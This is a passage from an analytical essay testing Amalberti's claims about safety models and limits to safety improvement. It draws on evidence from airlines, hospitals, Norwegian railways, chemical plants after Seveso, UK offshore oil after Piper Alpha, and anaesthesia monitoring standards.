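| 1988–97 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.7 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 2.1 |
| 2008–17 | 1 in 7.9 million | 2.9 |
| 2018–22 | 1 in 13.7 million | 1.7 |

The last period covers only five years, so its gain of 1.7 is about in line with the earlier pace. Flying became 39 times safer from the first row to the last, as MIT News also reports. Barnett remarks in newmobility.news' *MIT* (2024) that one might expect the risk to reach a level where it can't fall further. So far the risk has kept falling by about 7 per cent a year.

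Amalberti and colleagues thought in 2005 that airlines had already reached such a level, writing that the safety of global commercial aviation had been on a plateau of 1 in a million for years. In his 2016 slides, Amalberti still draws a vertical line just beyond 1 in a million on his chart of industries, labelled "No system beyond this point". Yet by Barnett's measure, a passenger's risk of death has fallen fivefold since 1998–2007. Amalberti counts catastrophes per exposure and Barnett counts passengers who die, so part of the fall could come from more people surviving crashes, though it would be surprising if that explained most of it.

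US airlines show how an industry can make gains like these. In 1997 a White House commission called for cutting the accident rate by a factor of five within ten years. Regulators, manufacturers, airlines and unions then formed the Commercial Aviation Safety Team. Its members studied past crashes and identified the deadliest types, such as flying a sound aircraft into the ground. They chose remedies by how much risk each would probably remove, and their organisations adopted these voluntarily. The team says that by 2007 this had cut the risk of death on US commercial flights by 83 per cent, or roughly sixfold.

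The team was assessing its own work, and its baseline was a bad period. In 1996 alone, two crashes killed 340 people, so the rate would probably have fallen somewhat anyway. But the improvement lasted. Between February 2009 and January 2025, no US airliner carrying passengers had a crash that killed more than one person. The programme was also clearly incremental, since it left the same regulator in charge of the same kind of standardised work.

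### One safety model or several?

Amalberti could reply that airlines changed their safety model partway through Barnett's series. He and his colleagues say that aviation made considerable efforts in the 1980s and 1990s to overcome the first three barriers. For example, airlines introduced crew resource management, which reduced the captain's authority by training captains to listen to junior colleagues and junior colleagues to speak up. If airlines became ultra-safe only during those decades, then only the later gains count as improvement within the ultra-safe model, and those gains are a factor of five, which is inside the tenfold limit. At the long-run pace of halving the risk every decade, the improvement would pass tenfold around 2030, so it will soon be possible to test this version of the claim.

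This reply creates a problem for his claim that a switch of model requires a changeover event, because he names no such event for airlines in those years. The most likely candidate is the 1977 collision of two jumbo jets at Tenerife, which killed 583 people and encouraged the new crew training. But that training spread among airlines over more than a decade, while their business changed little. Either airlines switched models without a changeover event, in which case such events are not necessary, or they became 39 times safer within one model, in which case there is no tenfold limit.

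The second option seems more likely for countries that had strong regulators throughout. Regulators there could already halt the work, so the clearest sign of a change in safety model is missing. The US Federal Aviation Administration, for example, grounded the DC-10 in 1979. Airlines' gains since then have been better teamwork in the cockpit and better equipment, including alarms that warn of approaching ground or other aircraft.

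Barnett's worldwide figures include many countries whose regulators were weak in 1968 and became stronger later. Some of the 39-fold gain may come from those countries changing their safety model, and the worldwide average doesn't distinguish those changes from improvement within a model.

### The hospital record

Hospitals present a different difficulty for Amalberti, because on the broadest measures they have barely improved at all.

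At the turn of the century, the US Institute of Medicine, an advisory body, called for hospitals to halve medical errors within five years. In *Temporal Trends in Rates of Patient Harm Resulting from Medical Care*, Landrigan and colleagues (2010) measured harm at ten hospitals in North Carolina, a state they chose because it had been unusually active in patient safety. Reviewers searched the records of 2,341 randomly selected admissions from 2002 to 2007 for "triggers", such as an order for an antidote, that can point to harm from treatment. Doctors then judged whether harm had occurred. They found 588 harms, or about 25 per 100 admissions, and considered 63 per cent of them preventable. The overall rate fell by an estimated 1 per cent a year, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

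*The Safety of Inpatient Health Care* (Bates et al., 2023) reviewed 2,809 admissions to 11 Massachusetts hospitals in 2018. Patients suffered at least one adverse event, meaning harm from their care rather than from their illness, in 23.6 per cent of admissions. The reviewers judged about a quarter of the events preventable. In the earlier North Carolina sample, about 18 per cent of patients had suffered harm. The two figures give no evidence of a large fall in harm over those years. They do not show that care got worse either, because the hospitals, the definitions and the quality of the records differed.

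A Dutch study that Amalberti cites in his slides used the same method twice, which makes its results easier to compare. Reviewers examined 11,883 patient records from 21 hospitals in 2004 and 20 hospitals in 2008, and the share of patients with an adverse event rose from 4.1 to 6.2 per cent.

A flat or rising line might mean that hospitals had improved as far as they could, but there are at least two other explanations. One is that the remedies had not reached most patients. Landrigan and colleagues noted that only 17 per cent of US hospitals had computerised ordering of drugs and tests, despite good evidence for it.

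Hospitals that applied a specific remedy thoroughly sometimes achieved large improvements. *An Intervention to Decrease Catheter-Related Bloodstream Infections in the ICU* (Pronovost et al., 2006) describes how about a hundred intensive care units, mostly in Michigan, introduced five simple precautions for inserting a tube into a large vein. Within eighteen months, the average infection rate fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 days of catheter use. The study had no control group, so some of the fall may have had other causes. Anaesthesia has also become much safer than hospital care as a whole.

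The other explanation is that hospitals used their gains to do more difficult work. Amalberti's slides list surgery on patients over 85 and new treatments for stroke among the advances that bring more complexity and more accidents, even as people live longer. A hospital could make each operation safer and still harm as many patients as before, because it operates on people it would once have turned away.

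The hospital record is poor evidence for a tenfold ceiling, because hospitals stalled long before they came near it. It also counts against the more hopeful half of Amalberti's claim, that an industry can improve tenfold without changing its safety model. Such an improvement may be possible in theory, but years of campaigns in hospitals fell far short of it.

### The paradox of very safe systems

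In *Navigating Safety*, Amalberti (2013) gives a separate argument for why progress should slow in industries that are already very safe. He describes technologies as having a life cycle of roughly 30 to 100 years. Inventors first get the technology to work, often at great risk to themselves. Engineers then spend a long period removing its defects, and safety improves quickly as a by-product. In the final period, safety becomes a goal in its own right, rules multiply and progress slows. Accidents are now rare, but the public tolerates them less than ever, and one more disaster can end the technology's use. He notes that aeroplanes were more dangerous than the last Zeppelins for about twenty years, yet the public accepted aeroplane crashes because it expected so much from the new technology. He expects piloted airliners to reach the end of their cycle around 2030 or 2040.

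An industry becomes safer by learning from its accidents, but once it is very safe, it has few accidents to learn from. The rules it keeps adding also erode managed safety, the ability of staff to cope with surprises.

*Challenges of improving safety in very safe transport systems* (Elvik and Voll, 2014) examined this argument using data from Norwegian railways from 1962 to 2011. In that period, 23 fatal train accidents killed 81 people, and two of the accidents accounted for 46 of the deaths. A ten-year average therefore depends mostly on whether it includes one of the big accidents.

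Elvik and Voll fitted a long-term trend and estimated that by 2011 the railways could expect 0.171 fatal train accidents a year, or about one every six years. If such accidents occur independently at a constant rate λ, the chance of having none in t years is e^(−λt). For five years this gives e^(−0.855), or 43 per cent. A programme that halved the accident rate would raise the chance to 65 per cent. Five years without a fatal accident would therefore be very weak evidence that the programme had worked.

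Airlines have the same problem in any single year. *Airline Safety* (Barnett, 2019) notes that four billion passengers flew in 2017 and seven died in accidents. At the average risk for that decade, about 500 would have died. 2017 was mostly a lucky year, since flying had not become seventy times safer.

Very safe industries therefore turn to incidents, which are much more common than accidents. Norwegian rail staff reported 2,722 incidents in 2002 and 15,995 in 2011. Elvik and Voll suggest that hazards may have been increasing, staff may have been getting better at catching them, or staff may have become more willing to report. The number of accidents per reported incident fell until 2007 and then stopped falling, which they consider too little evidence to decide among these explanations.

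They found clearer signs that people come to rely on the safeguards. Norwegian trains passed signals at danger almost 700 times a year, often because the signal was faulty, and in the decade after 2000 none of these events led to a collision. One driver told interviewers that he sometimes let the automatic train control do the braking. In March 2010, an operator at the Alnabru yard in Oslo released a track brake by mistake, and a set of empty container wagons rolled down to the harbour, where they killed three people. Staff were required to apply the parking brake on any train left for more than four hours, but nobody at the yard knew the rule, and they had worked for almost forty years without a serious accident.

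New rules also have drawbacks. Amalberti and colleagues say that European aviation regulators were issuing more than 200 new rules, policies and guidance documents a year and never withdrawing old ones. They also say that restrictions on blood donation cut the transmission of HIV and hepatitis tenfold over two decades but left fewer people able to give blood. In France, doctors responded to the contaminated-blood crisis partly by transfusing less, and severe anaemia reappeared.

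These effects are real but have not produced the slowdown Amalberti expected. Airlines made their largest safety gain of any decade in 2008–17, when they were already extremely safe. On Norwegian railways, the accident rate fell by more than 80 per cent over the fifty years, and Elvik and Voll could not tell whether a rise at the end of the period was due to chance.

Airlines probably avoided the problem by learning from events other than accidents. Many routinely analyse recordings from normal flights and collect confidential reports from crews, so they can study dangerous runway approaches without waiting for a crash. A railway can do the same with signals passed at danger, if it separates the dangerous ones from the false alarms.

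The paradox is more useful for explaining how a very safe industry fails. In 2018 and 2019, two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, killing 346 people, after software added to meet handling requirements repeatedly pushed the nose down. Amalberti warned about this kind of accident, in which a protective layer causes the harm and the crew has no practice in dealing with it. Even with both crashes included, 2018–22 was the safest period in Barnett's series.

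### Is there a ceiling near ten?

Over about half a century, Himalayan climbing became hardly any safer, Norwegian railways became at least five times safer, and airlines became 39 times safer. A factor of ten has no special significance in these records. If every industry could improve by the same factor within its safety model, these numbers would probably be closer together.

The evidence does support a looser idea from the 2005 article, which is that the trades that improved most were willing to give up some output for safety. An airline cancels the flight when the weather is bad enough. A climber who wants the summit, however, will tend to use better equipment and skills to attempt harder climbs, and a hospital that has to treat whoever arrives will tend to use them to treat sicker patients. A ceiling of this kind is plausible, but its height depends on what the trade refuses to give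 up, and nobody can calculate it in advance from the gap between the best and worst operators.

Total harm alone is also a poor guide to whether an industry has hit such a ceiling. A better measure is the risk of the same task under the same conditions, such as the same operation on patients of the same age and health. If that risk has stopped falling too, either people are not using the available remedies or those remedies can reduce it no further. If it is falling while total harm stays level, the industry is getting better at its work and using the improvement to take on more dangerous work. Further improvement of the same kind will then do little to reduce total harm unless someone also limits what the industry attempts.

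## When has a disaster changed an industry's safety model, and when has it not?

Industries rarely limit their own output for safety, so someone outside the industry usually has to. Amalberti expects regulators to do this after a shock, and his example is the European chemical industry. UK offshore oil is a second, better documented case. Rules change after almost any serious accident, so the test in both cases is whether anyone gained lasting power to refuse or halt work across the whole sector.

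### The European chemical industry after Seveso

On Saturday 10 July 1976, operators at the ICMESA chemical plant north of Milan shut down for the weekend and left an unfinished batch of trichlorophenol in the reactor. Heat remaining in the vessel set off an unmonitored reaction. Some hours later a safety disc burst, and a cloud containing dioxin, a very toxic by-product, drifted over the town of Seveso. Nobody died at the time, but about 200 people, mostly children, developed a disfiguring skin disease, and the authorities slaughtered tens of thousands of animals. The authorities did not know at first what the cloud contained, so they took about two weeks to evacuate more than 700 residents.

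Europe's governments were already worried about chemical plants after an explosion at Flixborough in England killed 28 workers in June 1974. The plant's staff had removed a cracked reactor and bridged the gap with a temporary pipe so that production could continue. Their only drawing of the pipe was a chalk sketch on the workshop floor. The works engineer's post was vacant, and the official inquiry found that nobody who designed or built the pipe had the mechanical engineering competence for the job. The staff improvised, as people do under the ultra-adaptive model, but they lacked the expertise that model depends on and needed no outside approval. After the explosion, the British government set up an expert committee on major hazards, which proposed that companies holding large amounts of dangerous substances should notify the authorities and show that they had studied what could go wrong.

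The European directive of 1982 took a similar approach. Manufacturers had to be able to prove to the authorities at any time that they had identified their major hazards, taken suitable precautions and trained their staff. Those with the largest quantities of dangerous substances also had to submit a written account of their processes, the accidents that could happen and their emergency plans. Governments had to make sure that neighbours knew what to do in an accident, which nobody in Seveso had known.

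Engineers' new daily practice consisted largely of systematic hazard studies. Amalberti's *The Keys to a Successful Systemic Approach to Risk Management* lists one such method, HAZOP. A team divides the plant into small parts and works through a list of keywords for each, asking what would happen if, for example, there were no flow, or too much. The British company ICI had developed HAZOP in the 1960s, so the best companies were using it well before the directive. The law mainly pushed the others to catch up.

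The industry could no longer improvise changes to its plants. Before making a modification that could affect a major hazard, a manufacturer had to review the precautions and, where necessary, inform the authorities. Under such a rule, the staff at Flixborough could not legally have built their pipe from a chalk sketch and restarted the plant.

It is hard to establish whether these changes made chemical plants safer. Amalberti gives no accident figures for the industry before and after them. The directive created the European Commission's register of major accidents, which begins in 1984, so there is no comparable earlier series. Plants would probably have become safer anyway. Fatal injuries to British employees in all industries fell by 73 per cent between 1974 and 2007, partly because many people moved from dangerous trades into offices. Disasters also continued. In 2001 an explosion at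 a fertiliser factory in Toulouse, which was subject to the European rules, killed about 30 people.

Amalberti calls the industry's switch to the high-reliability model "definitive", though in the same sentence he says that some of the industry still follows models from the 1960s and 1970s. The legal history also suggests a slow change. Italy, where the accident happened, did not put the directive into national law until 1988. Only the replacement directive of 1996 obliged every member state to prohibit the operation of a site whose precautions were seriously deficient, though some countries, including Britain, already had the power to do this. Europe as a whole took twenty years, and had several more accidents, before it agreed on who must stop a dangerous plant. It is reasonable to call this a changeover, but misleading to attribute it to one event.

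### UK offshore oil: three accidents and one changeover

*The Significance of Regulatory Orientation in Occupational Health and Safety Offshore* (Paterson, 2011) traces British regulation of offshore safety from the first licences. In 1964 the government wanted North Sea gas quickly, so it applied its onshore licensing rules from the 1930s to the seabed. The minister told companies to follow an industry code of safe practice, which had no legal force. If a company ignored it, about the only penalty was to revoke the licence. In December 1965 BP's drilling rig *Sea Gem* sank, and thirteen men died.

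The inquiry recommended a detailed statutory code with proper penalties and cited the United States as an example, although it also thought the industry so large and complex that generalising about it could be dangerous. Parliament passed an enabling act in 1971, but officials did not finish the eleven sets of regulations until 1980. The rules on controlling wells came last, after the large Forties, Brent and Piper fields had started producing.

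Meanwhile, the government was moving in the opposite direction onshore. In 1972 a committee under Lord Robens concluded that Britain had too much safety law, and that the law encouraged people to think of safety as the government's job. Parliament responded with the Health and Safety at Work Act of 1974, which favours goal-setting, where the law states the result employers must achieve and lets them choose how. The act also replaced separate industry inspectorates with a single regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE).

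The old and new systems ran side by side offshore. The Petroleum Engineering Division of the Department of Energy kept control of inspection, although it also licensed exploration and production. After a well blew out on Norway's Ekofisk Bravo platform in 1977, killing no one, the British government appointed the Burgoyne committee to review offshore safety. In 1980 the committee recommended leaving the Department of Energy in charge. Two members dissented and warned that the regulator and the industry might have the same values.

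On 6 July 1988 workers on the Piper Alpha platform started a pump that was still under maintenance. The platform had a permit-to-work system, a paper procedure meant to prevent this, but one shift had not properly told the next about the pump. Gas escaped and exploded, disabling the emergency systems. Two neighbouring platforms kept pumping oil and gas into the shared pipelines, and Piper Alpha's manager took no initiative to save lives. The disaster killed 167 men.

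Lord Cullen, a Scottish judge, conducted a 13-month inquiry (Vielvoye, 1990). He found that the operator, Occidental, had a superficial attitude to major emergencies and that its staff often ignored safety arrangements. He also called the government's inspections "superficial to the point of being of little use". The sector had detailed rules and an official inspector, much like an ultra-safe industry, but in practice the people on the platform decided how closely to follow the rules, and nobody outside was in a position to notice.

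The government accepted all 106 of Cullen's recommendations. Two of them changed who controlled the work by moving responsibility for offshore safety from the Department of Energy to the HSE and requiring every operator to submit a safety case for each installation. Under the 1992 regulations, an installation could not operate until the HSE had accepted its safety case. Operators finished putting this system in place in November 1995, more than seven years after the disaster, according to *Offshore Northern Europe U.K. Offshore Safety Regime Raises New Challenges* (Baily, 1996).

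A safety case had to show that the company's management system would keep it within the law, that the company had identified every hazard that could cause a major accident, and that the risks were as low as reasonably practicable. In British law, this last requirement means that a company may leave out a precaution only if the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. Cullen wanted each case to provide for a temporary refuge in a fire and a way off the platform. On Piper Alpha, many men had waited in the accommodation block for instructions but received none.

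After its safety case was accepted, an operator could face criminal prosecution for failing to follow the procedures in it. The operator needed a new acceptance for any revision that materially changed the case, and had to resubmit the whole case every three years.

Amalberti says that an industry loses flexibility when it changes its safety model. Here, operators lost the freedom to start production, or change an installation substantially, on their own authority. But they gained more say in how to make an installation safe, because Cullen wanted goal-setting rules to replace the detailed ones as far as possible. He thought detailed rules had taught companies to aim at compliance instead of looking for the hazards on their own platforms. By 2004 the HSE had noticed that companies increasingly found the paperwork excessive and that each resubmission achieved less than the last. It replaced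 the three-yearly resubmission with a review every five years.

Vincent and Amalberti divide the oil industry between two safety models, so it is less clear which model the sector left and which it joined. The change in who could stop the work is clearer. Before 1988, a department with an interest in production formally had that power, but in practice often nobody did. Afterwards, a separate safety regulator had it, and every installation needed the regulator's acceptance. That change covered the whole sector and has lasted more than thirty years, which makes Piper Alpha the stronger of the two examples.

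### Did the new regime make platforms safer?

A comparison of deaths before and after 1988 depends mostly on the number of disasters in each period. *Offshore Safety Management Systems* notes that major disasters pushed up the fatality statistics of a sector whose safety performance was normally good. Between 1965 and 1988, two accidents on UK installations, the *Sea Gem* and Piper Alpha, each killed more than ten people. No accident did in the following thirty years, excluding helicopter crashes on the way to and from the platforms.

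Two such accidents in 24 years is one every twelve years. If that rate had continued and accidents were independent, the chance of none in thirty years would be e^(−2.5), or about 8 per cent. This is some evidence of improvement. But if only accidents as large as Piper Alpha count, the old rate is one in 24 years and the chance rises to 29 per cent. Both calculations probably overstate the old rate, because the earlier period ends with the disaster that made people interested in it.

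Oil and gas leaks are much more common than disasters and can cause them. Acheampong, Phimister and Kemp, in *What Difference has the Cullen Report made?*, analysed leaks from 1995 to 2011, adjusting for the number of installations and their type, age, location and water depth. The number of leaks fell by 3.2 per cent a year, or about 40 per cent over the whole period. Major leaks fell faster, from an average of 19 in 1997/98 to 3.6 in 2011/12.

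Energy Voice, reporting on the study, attributed the fall to the safety-case regime. The data do not justify this, because they cover neither the years before the regulations came into force nor a sector that kept the old system. The result also depends on what else is in the model. When Acheampong and colleagues add the price of oil, the estimated fall shrinks to 0.8 per cent a year and is statistically indistinguishable from zero. In a second model, which handles the unevenness of the data better, the estimate grows to about 5 per cent but is still statistically indistinguishable from zero.

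The timing is awkward too. In the version of the model that estimates each year separately, leaks stayed within about 8 per cent of their 1995 level until 2004. They then dropped, and in 2008–10 they were about 40 per cent lower. (The estimate for 2011 is nearly five times the 1995 level. That is probably a quirk of the model, since Energy Voice puts the actual number of leaks at just over 100 in 2011, compared with more than 300 at the peak in 1994.)

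Around 2004, HSE began a programme that examined about 100 offshore installations, after its inspectors became concerned that the infrastructure was deteriorating. Paterson reports that operators had trouble keeping track of which equipment was defective or overdue for maintenance. This closely resembles what went wrong on Piper Alpha, even though these installations had accepted safety cases. Leaks fell during and after the programme, but rising oil prices also gave companies more money for maintenance, so the inspections may not have caused the fall.

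The companies had also started spending before the law changed. The head of their trade association estimated in Oil & Gas Journal's *Industry Embraces Cullen Report Recommendations* that they would have spent £750 million on safety between the disaster and the end of 1990. Some of the improvement probably came from this spending and would have happened without safety cases.

These figures are compatible with a large benefit from the changeover, a small one, or one that came only when the new regulator used its powers. They show no sudden jump in safety. Leaks fell less than half as fast as the risk of dying on an airline flight, which fell by about 7 per cent a year, mostly without a change of safety model. Thirty years after Piper Alpha, the HSE said that some operators had recently come "perilously close to disaster", according to The Press and Journal's *Piper Alpha Cullen report left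 no stone unturned*.

### Disasters that left the safety model in place

**Bhopal.** On the night of 2 December 1984, water got into a tank of methyl isocyanate at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, run by a subsidiary of the American company Union Carbide. About 40 tonnes of toxic gas escaped over the surrounding districts. It killed several thousand people within days, and many more died later from its effects. The death toll was far higher than at Seveso.

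The North American industry responded with a voluntary programme called Responsible Care, which began in Canada in 1985 and reached the United States in 1988. Chemical companies share a reputation because the public seldom distinguishes between them, so each had reason to want the others to behave better. The US trade association required its members to accept a set of principles and adopt codes of management practice on matters such as process safety and pollution. But it did not send independent inspectors or set penalties for members that did nothing.

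Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000), in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*, tested the programme using American companies' toxic emissions from 1987 to 1996, adjusted for factory size and type. Companies that polluted more were more likely to be members. After the programme began, members improved more slowly than non-members. King and Lenox attribute this to opportunism, since a company could join and gain respectability without paying for any improvement.

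Stephen Finger and Shanti Gamper-Rabindran (2013) studied accidents rather than emissions. In *Testing the Effects of Self-Regulation on Industrial Accidents*, they estimated that the programme cut the likelihood of an accident at members' plants by more than half. If the estimate is right, that is a large incremental improvement. The results for accidents and emissions may differ because an explosion can destroy a company's own factory, while ordinary pollution mostly harms other people.

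Bhopal also led to new American laws. From 1986 many factories had to disclose their toxic releases, which is where King and Lenox got their data, and from 1992 plants with dangerous processes had to analyze their hazards. But an American chemical company still did not need a regulator to accept its safety arrangements before it started a plant.

**The financial crisis of 2008.** After the crisis, nobody turned trading into a supervised routine like flying an airliner. Amalberti's explanation is that nobody with influence would give up the freedom to make money competitively, and that past successes had made people attached to that freedom.

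He goes too far in saying that the proposals never got past good intentions. International rules raised the high-quality capital that banks must hold from 2 to 7 per cent of their risk-weighted assets, including a buffer. The US Federal Reserve began annual stress tests and could stop a large bank from paying dividends if it failed the test. These were serious improvements to the existing model, in which banks still chose their own risks and made their money by taking them. But in 2018 Congress relaxed some of the rules for medium-sized banks, and when one of them, Silicon Valley Bank, collapsed in 2023, the Federal Reserve's own review listed weaker rules and supervision among the causes.

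**Fukushima.** After an earthquake and tsunami in March 2011, three reactors melted down at the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Nuclear power already followed the ultra-safe model, and Amalberti describes how the industry responded by applying it more strictly. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, regulators had checked whether plants could withstand an airliner crash. After Fukushima, they checked whether plants could withstand earthquakes and floods, and ordered reinforcements. Each round of checks added another event that plants must survive, but did little to prepare staff for events that were not on the list.

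Some countries did more. Japan replaced its nuclear regulator, which had been too close to the industry, with a more independent one. Germany chose Perrow's option of giving up the technology and closed its last reactors in 2023. The French operator EDF created a rapid-response force of about 300 people who can bring pumps and generators to any of its plants within a day. This is close to the team of expert improvisers that Amalberti had dismissed as unfeasible because they would sit idle for decades. EDF avoided that idleness by sharing one force among all its plants and giving its members ordinary plant jobs between emergencies. The force is a useful exception to Amalberti's claim about mixing, but EDF still used the ultra-safe model for everyday operation.

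### What a disaster can and cannot do

Political scientists have studied why some events lead to new policy and others do not. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), John Kingdon described three "streams" that run largely independently. In the problem stream, people come to see a condition as something the government should fix. In the policy stream, specialists develop and argue over proposals, often for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, the public mood and pressure from organised interests. Large changes become possible when all three meet. Kingdon called these brief moments policy windows.

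A disaster mainly acts on the problem stream. In *After Disaster* (1997), Thomas Birkland used the term "focusing event" for a sudden, fairly rare event that does harm or reveals the possibility of greater harm, and that the public and policymakers learn of at the same time. He compared what Congress discussed after different kinds of event. Earthquakes led to debate about prevention because an organised community of scientists and engineers was ready to use each one. Hurricanes, which had no comparable community, mostly led to debate about relief. Nuclear accidents such as Three Mile Island set two organised camps against each other.

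This explains why shock alone achieves so little. The same point applies to hopes that an AI "warning shot", an incident short of catastrophe, will bring strict regulation. After a disaster, politicians want to act within months, so they take whatever proposal is available and give it to whatever agency exists. The *Sea Gem* inquiry recommended the detailed American-style rules that were available, and Britain was left with them for more than twenty years. Cullen could draw on a goal-setting law that had been working onshore since the 1970s, and on a regulator with more than a decade of experience in applying it.

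The politics were also unusually favourable to change in 1990. The Department of Energy could hardly defend its inspections, and the operators did not resist. Oil & Gas Journal reported that the operators' trade association had proposed to the inquiry both a single regulator and formal safety assessments.

The Deepwater Horizon blowout in the Gulf of Mexico in 2010 killed eleven workers and caused an enormous oil spill. A number of observers recommended that the US adopt the British safety case. The US government split up its offshore agency, which had combined safety with promoting production and collecting revenue, just as the British department had combined safety with licensing. It also required companies to have safety management systems, but it did not make drilling depend on a regulator's acceptance of a safety case. One likely reason is that Britain could transfer the job of judging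 safety cases to the HSE, while no American agency had the staff or experience to do it.

| Event | Was a different approach ready? | Was a regulator able to run it? | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| *Sea Gem*, 1965 | Only detailed rules | No | Slow rule-making, weak inspection |
| Seveso, 1976 | Yes, from the work after Flixborough | In some countries | Gradual changeover |
| Ekofisk Bravo, 1977 (effect in UK) | Yes, goal-setting law | Yes, but another department kept control | No change |
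| Bhopal, 1984 (effect in US) | Partly, in Europe | Partly | Voluntary programme, new reporting and process rules |
| Piper Alpha, 1988 | Yes | Yes | Changeover |
| Financial crisis, 2008 | Yes, but banks opposed the radical proposals | Partly | More capital, same model |
| Deepwater Horizon, 2010 | Yes, the British safety case | No | New agencies, no safety cases |
| Fukushima, 2011 | No | Yes, in most countries | Existing model reinforced |

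Both changeovers happened where a proposal was ready and at least some regulators could carry it out. Britain already met these two conditions in 1980, but no disaster had made the existing arrangement indefensible, and the Burgoyne committee looked at the same problem and left things as they were. This is the best evidence in the table that Piper Alpha itself made a difference, because the industry, the proposal and the rival regulators were largely the same in 1980 as after the disaster.

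The table suggests a pattern but does not test it, because it covers only eight cases and the people who judged readiness knew how each one ended. They may have called a proposal "ready" because a government adopted it. Researchers could test the pattern by checking, before the next disaster, whether a draft law exists and whether a named agency has the staff and legal power to enforce it.

### The problem of starting from disasters

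All these cases start with a disaster, which biases what they can show about the causes of reform. A dangerous industry has nearly always had a recent disaster that a historian can put at the beginning of the story. Suppose an industry has a notorious accident every five years on average, and the timing of its reforms is unrelated to these accidents. The chance that at least one accident falls in the ten years before a given reform is 1 − e^(−2), or 86 per cent, so most reforms would appear to be responses to a disaster even though none were prompted by one.

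The Seveso directive might have come about without the Seveso accident. It arrived six years afterwards, and the British work behind it began after an earlier accident at Flixborough. The directive's popular name encourages people to credit Seveso alone, but Flixborough might have led to something similar a few years later. The evidence that Piper Alpha changed the safety model is stronger, because the government had considered and rejected the main reform eight years earlier, and the chain from inquiry to law is short and well documented. Even so, the operators' willingness to accept a single regulator suggests that the old arrangement had little support left, and the disaster may have brought forward a change that was coming anyway.

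A better method would be to list all accidents above a size fixed in advance and count how many led to a change of safety model, then list all changes of safety model and count how many followed an accident. Nobody seems to have done both. The first list would be long, and most of its accidents would probably have led only to an inquiry and a few new rules. The second would have to include industries that changed without a disaster, which a history organised around famous accidents leaves out.

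Even deciding how large an event must be for the first list is difficult. If the number of deaths were the measure, Bhopal should have changed the chemical industry's safety model far more than Seveso did. Amalberti's criterion is that the event must affect an entire profession and its economy, but the financial crisis met it more fully than any other case here and brought no switch. Whether an event is large enough seems to depend less on the harm than on whether people can still defend the existing arrangement afterwards, which is very hard to measure in advance.

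## Has any industry changed its safety model without a disaster?

Anaesthesia, genetic engineering, American aviation and American nuclear power all changed how they managed risk without an accident on the scale of Piper Alpha. A case counts against Amalberti's claim only if the industry changed its safety model, rather than merely improving it, without a real trigger. What pushed people to act also matters, because the same pressure might work elsewhere. The nuclear case is borderline because it began with an accident, although the accident killed nobody at the time.

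### Anaesthesia and the cost of lawsuits

Into the 1980s, some American anaesthetists would leave an unconscious patient on a ventilator while they took a break or fetched equipment. Others did crosswords, looking up about every five minutes to write down the vital signs. This was dangerous because a breathing tube can come loose, or go into the gullet instead of the windpipe, and the patient can suffer brain damage within minutes. *ASA 1986 Monitoring Standards Launched New Era of Care, Improved Patient Safety* (Eichhorn, 2020) describes these habits and how the profession gave them up.

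No single accident started the reform. Malpractice lawsuits had been multiplying since the mid-1970s, and in 1982 an ABC television programme reported that 6,000 people would die or suffer brain damage under anaesthesia. At Harvard's nine teaching hospitals, anaesthetists were 3 per cent of the medical faculty but accounted for over 12 per cent of malpractice payouts. The hospitals insured themselves, so they bore this cost directly. *Standards for Patient Monitoring During Anesthesia at Harvard Medical School* (Eichhorn, Cooper and colleagues, 1987) explains that questions from the insurer led a committee of anaesthetists to review past claims. The committee concluded that closer monitoring would have prevented many of the accidents.

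In March 1985 the Harvard departments adopted a short list of safety standards. An anaesthetist had to stay with the patient throughout, measure blood pressure and heart rate at least every five minutes, keep the heart trace on display, and monitor breathing and circulation continuously. An alarm had to sound if the ventilator became disconnected. The committee made all the standards mandatory, with little dissent.

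The Arizona Society of Anesthesiologists had published similar guidelines a month earlier. Gravenstein (1986), in *Is There Minimal Essential Monitoring?*, compared the two lists and warned readers that they would find no scientific evidence that either would help the average patient. He expected the lists to spread anyway, because once respected experts had published one, any anaesthetist who ignored it would have to explain what harm following it could have done.

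The American Society of Anesthesiologists (ASA) adopted national standards in October 1986, nineteen months after Harvard. The Anesthesia Patient Safety Foundation (APSF) reported that the ASA's committee had also worked from insurers' files on past accidents. The vote was easy, partly because most anaesthetists already did much of what the standards required. The committee also did not require the most contentious item, pulse oximetry, which uses a finger clip to measure oxygen in the blood. It only "encouraged" oximetry because there were not yet enough devices. Oximetry became mandatory in 1989.

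The ASA had no inspectors, but it called the rules "standards of care" rather than guidelines. According to Eichhorn, this meant that an anaesthetist who deliberately ignored them and injured a patient was certain to lose in court. Insurers also put pressure on anaesthetists to comply. APSF's *CA Insurer Notes Fewer Claims, Lower Premiums* describes a Californian company that was writing the standards into its policies, and APSF's *Anesthesiologists’ Claims, Insurance Premiums Reduced* reports that other insurers gave discounts to anaesthetists who followed them.

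### Did the standards make anaesthesia safer?

The best-known evidence is a before-and-after count of accidents at the Harvard hospitals, published four years after the change in *Prevention of Intraoperative Anesthesia Accidents and Related Severe Injury through Safety Monitoring* (Eichhorn, 1989). Eichhorn had chaired the Harvard committee and served as secretary of the national one, so he was assessing his own reform.

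Eichhorn found 11 major accidents due solely to anaesthesia in just over a million cases between 1976 and 1988. Eight were preventable failures to ventilate the patient or supply enough oxygen. Only one of the 11 came after the standards, but the fall in the accident rate was not statistically significant. Islam and Auerbach review this count and the other evidence in *The Impact Of Intraoperative Monitoring On Patient Safety*.

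A rough calculation shows why. About a quarter of the period came after the change. If accidents were equally likely throughout, the chance that at most one of the eleven would fall in that quarter is

0.75¹¹ + 11 × 0.25 × 0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.20

So even useless standards would have produced a result this good about one time in five.

Pierce's *Anesthesiologists' Malpractice Premiums Declining* gives a more impressive figure for the same hospitals, with no catastrophic accidents in some 280,000 anaesthetics since August 1985. The old rate of about one accident in 75,000 implies 3.7 accidents in that many anaesthetics, and only about a 2 per cent chance of none. But the count apparently begins just after the one accident that Eichhorn places after the change, and starting it a few weeks earlier would make the evidence weak.

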